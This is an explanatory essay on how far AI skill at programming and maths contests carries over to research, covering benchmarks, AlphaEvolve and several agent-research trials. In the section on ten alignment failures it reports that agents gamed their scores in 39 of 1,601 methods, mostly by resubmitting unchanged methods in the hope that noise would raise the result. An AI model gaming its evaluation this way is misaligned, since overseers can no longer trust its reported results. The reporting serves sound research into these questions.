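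### Solving problems as a means to other ends

In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians solve problems mainly as a means to other ends. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the reason for the journey. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution. He warned that if AI systems reach the solution too quickly, people may never explore other approaches or have the ideas those approaches would have produced.

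The history of distance problems partly supports him. Guth and Katz's solution brought new tools into geometry, which mathematicians later used to solve many other problems. Gowers had expected the unit distance conjecture to require a similarly big idea. The counterexample settled the question without one, and Bloom thought some specialists would be disappointed by how little they could learn about geometry from it.

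But the counterexample also led to further research. Bloom and his colleagues understood the construction well enough to change it, which allowed them to disprove the sum-product conjecture. In October, another of OpenAI's proofs turned out to bear directly on the research of Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London. He told the Financial Times that it made his work simpler, but he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof.

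## Programming contests and research in computing

OpenAI's models outscored every student team at the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Much research in computing is experimental. Researchers change a program or a way of training a model, run it many times, and try to work out what made the difference. A programming contest therefore may not be a better guide to such research than a mathematics Olympiad, even though contestants and computing researchers both spend much of their time writing programs.

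### A contest task and a research task

In one problem from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, contestants are given two strings of 0s and 1s, S and T. They must find the smallest number of digits to change in T so that it appears somewhere inside S. If S is 00110 and T is 101, T can line up with S in three places, where it differs by one, two and two digits, so the answer is 1.

The strings can have up to a million digits, and the program gets three seconds. Comparing T with S directly at every position could take 250 billion steps. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, explain a faster solution. The number of differences at position i is

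Σ Sᵢ₊ⱼ(1 − Tⱼ) + Σ (1 − Sᵢ₊ⱼ)Tⱼ

where j runs over the digits of T. The first sum counts the places where S has a 1 and T has a 0, and the second counts the reverse. Sums of this form also occur in long multiplication, and a standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, can calculate them for every position at once in tens of millions of steps. A contestant who knows the algorithm has to recognise that it applies and then write it without mistakes.

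Researchers have to find their own tasks, and their results can be ambiguous. Suppose a researcher suspects that a new training method makes spam filters more accurate. The new method scores 71 percent and the old one 70, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. If the methods were equally good, the new one would still lead by at least a point about 24 percent of the time, but its average over 16 runs of each would lead by that much only about 0.2 percent of the time. The researcher must decide whether the idea is worth 32 runs, which emails to test it on, and what to try next if the lead disappears.

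OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, divides AI research into six phases that Epoch AI proposed: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The AtCoder problem tests building and a small part of designing.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

Zheng and colleagues collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI up to April 2025, capturing each during its contest, before anyone had posted a solution. Olympiad medallists labelled the skills each problem required. Problems and contestants are rated on the same scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy and those above 3,000 as hard.

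The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1 percent of the easy problems and 53.5 percent of the medium ones in a single attempt without tools. No model in the test solved a hard problem.

The zero is less surprising given the usual formula for such ratings, under which an entrant rated R solves a problem rated D with probability 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400)). The table applies this formula to o4-mini-high and two later Google models, using ratings that The Decoder listed when Google released the newer of the two in February 2026.

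| Model | Rating | Problem rated 2,500 | Problem rated 3,000 | Problem rated 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2,116 | 10% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,439 | 41% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,887 | 90% | 34% | 3% |

In 2025, o4-mini-high already ranked above 98 percent of human contestants, and a person with its rating would also have solved almost no hard problems. Google DeepMind itself reported Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 2,887, and the benchmark's problems change over time, so the comparison with 2025 is rough. If the rating is right, the model should solve about a third of the easiest problems in the hard tier.

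Forecasters have been cautious about the rest of that tier. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected the best model to solve at least 60 percent of the hard problems by 2030. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three other benchmarks.

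A model can earn a medal while failing hard problems, as happened at the IMO. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) tested models on past contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the silver threshold on one IOI paper and the bronze threshold on five. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the same model solved a quarter of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Some of the past contest problems may also have been in its training data.

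The types of problem that models failed are more informative than the totals. Models did well where a known technique or a systematic derivation was enough, but most had ratings below 1,500 on problems that depend on noticing something. In one such problem, two players take turns painting over cells in a row of red and blue cells. If the colours are equally common, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches in which they alternate. A contestant can calculate a value for each short length and notice that, from length 100, the values repeat every 34. The contestant has then run a small experiment and formed a conjecture, and the program passes even if the contestant cannot prove the pattern.

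Zheng and colleagues also compared 125 failed programs by OpenAI's o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors than the people did in the logic of its algorithms, and 25 fewer errors in turning them into code. If that pattern carried over to research, AI systems would be better at building experiments than at choosing them.

Easier programming tests can no longer separate the leading models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) showed the top seven models within 2.3 percentage points of one another in September 2026 on the original LiveCodeBench, an older set of problems. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then seven months old, was sixth with 88.5 percent.

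### AlphaEvolve and problems with a computable score

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that improved on some known mathematical results, searches for better programs by repeated trial. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the steps:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
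2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs it has found so far and shows them to language models.
3. The models write changed versions.
4. The evaluator runs each version and scores it.
5. The best correct versions join the collection, and the cycle starts again.

The collection of programs may fill up with near-copies of an early success. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by developing several groups separately, or by keeping the best program of each length and complexity.

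The method suits problems with a computable score because a computer can reject failed ideas quickly. Suppose one change in 1,000 is an improvement. If the evaluator takes ten seconds per change, testing 1,000 changes takes less than three hours on one computer. If an expert had to spend an hour judging each change, the search would take about six working months. A numerical score also shows small improvements that later versions can build on, which a contest judge's pass-or-fail verdict does not.

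Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve in theoretical computer science. One group proved new limits on how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The limits hold if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. Proofs of this kind often depend on finding a small structure with special properties that a program can check. By May 2026, another group had adapted AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations that Google's chips run on encrypted data.

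A strong search procedure can make up for a weaker model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve that can run on open-weight models. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems, although the two systems may have used different amounts of computation.

Somebody still has to write the evaluator, which can be hard. An evaluator that measured only speed, for example, would reward a fast program that gives wrong answers. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. In a programming contest, the setters do this work in advance.

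### Ten alignment failures

Machine-learning research can also be scored by computer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as lying under pressure and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Two of the three researchers are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, so the results are largely the company's own.

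Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, chose a training method and wrote it up, and another AI model checked its code against the rules. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored that model on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their scores, so each could build on the others' successes.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

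(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that improve all of them. Shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.28 but a geometric mean of 0.2, and a single share of zero makes the overall score zero.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the results depended on people choosing a good set of benchmarks.

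The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the agents could keep testing and revising their ideas, which the researchers could not do. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities, which suggests that untested ideas were at a severe disadvantage.

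The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the comparison with people as direct.

Most of the agents' methods adapted published ones. In the work on models agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, building on a technique from 2023. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. A good starting idea may matter less when a trial takes half an hour and returns a number, because the agents can quickly find out what works.

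Agents cheated to try to improve their scores in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that chance would give it a better score. Human researchers can do the same with noisy results, but contest entrants cannot, because the judge's tests give a correct program the same verdict every time.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions without a fixed score. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of language models' personalities and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was designed for.

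The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded each paper from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents completed the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted the outcome wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

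The agents chose and interpreted their experiments badly. The agent working on personalities had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because some early results were positive. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which a few failed attempts cannot establish. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

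The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Neither abandoned its approach and started again, although both had plenty of money left.

Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about shifted data to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the stick-cutting problem from the 2026 IMO. Running on OpenAI's own software for agents, it did find a realistic data set, but it spent most of its budget switching between ideas, and its experiments were again too small to support a new contribution. A model can therefore solve hard contest problems and still fail at a research question that requires it to plan its own experiments.

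Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions themselves. Some of the team had also argued publicly that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly into superintelligence. The study had no comparison group of people working under the same six-day limit, so it does not show how much a skilled newcomer would have achieved. But limited time does not explain why the agents left so much of their budget unspent, and the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number.

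### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. The company means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made all the measurements behind this claim itself.

According to the same report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. The definition of an intern allows for such help. An intervention may be anything from answering a brief question to correcting the whole approach, so the figure does not show how much of the work people did.

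OpenAI also reports that, by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed experiment would raise the figure as much as a day that leads to a discovery.

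High-level planning is a tiny part of what the agents write. This alone is weak evidence that they plan badly, because a decision that directs a month of work may fit in a paragraph. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its definition of an intern excludes the part of research that the agents in the NeurIPS trial were worst at.

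### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

One explanation for these results is that contest skill carries over better to research where a program can check answers quickly than to research that depends on judgement or slow experiments. The two machine-learning trials can be usefully compared because both used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents succeeded when people had fixed the benchmarks and each run took half an hour, but failed when they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Similarly, models scored much lower on FrontierScience's long research tasks than on its short-answer Olympiad questions.

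Checking may account for only part of the gap, though, because the two trials differed in other ways. The agents working on alignment failures shared results and made about 150 attempts, while each NeurIPS question went to one main agent that had to produce a whole paper. Beating an untrained model on a benchmark is also easier than satisfying an expert who has spent months on the question.

Some evidence counts against the simplest form of the explanation. LiveCodeBench Pro checks solutions fully automatically, yet in 2025 every model failed its hard problems. Allowing o4-mini, at its medium setting, up to ten attempts per problem raised its rating from 1,793 to 2,334, but it still solved no hard problems. EsoLang-Bench also checked programs automatically, and models without tools solved few of its problems in rare languages. Automatic checking helps only if a system sometimes produces an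 attempt that is correct or close enough to improve.

In the opposite kind of counterexample, an AI system succeeds without an automatic check. Kirgis and colleagues list two papers by AI systems that passed peer review in 2025. One of three papers from the AI company Sakana scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The company Intology says ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

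These cases are weaker evidence than they appear. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. Blind reviewers also spend far less time on a question than its original authors. The models behind the two accepted papers were older than those that failed in 2026, so the different outcomes are probably due more to the graders than to the systems.

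OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a better counterexample, because mathematicians had to check it themselves. The explanation therefore also has to cover slow checks, provided that experts agree on the standard, as they largely do for proofs.

The question about shifted data shows another problem with the explanation. A researcher can score a detector by counting how often it raises an alarm when the data have changed and when they have not. The agent could have calculated this score at any time, but it had difficulty choosing realistic data and judging how many failures would justify giving up. A problem may be easy to check only after somebody has made the choices that turn it into something like a contest problem.

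A bad choice at that stage can also go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise, and that both people and AI agents may miss systematic errors in the results. If they do, an agent would get credit for a convincing mistake. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS trial do not yet solve this problem. They rejected most drafts, but both papers were poor, so the trial could not show whether they would have recognised a good one.

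Nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly by giving agents the same research question with and without a fixed score. Researchers could give one group of agents the data sets, comparisons and scoring rule from the two NeurIPS papers, and give another group only the question. If the first group did much better, a large part of the agents' difficulty would be deciding what to measure. Repeating the trial with models of different contest ratings would also show whether contest skill helps in either case.
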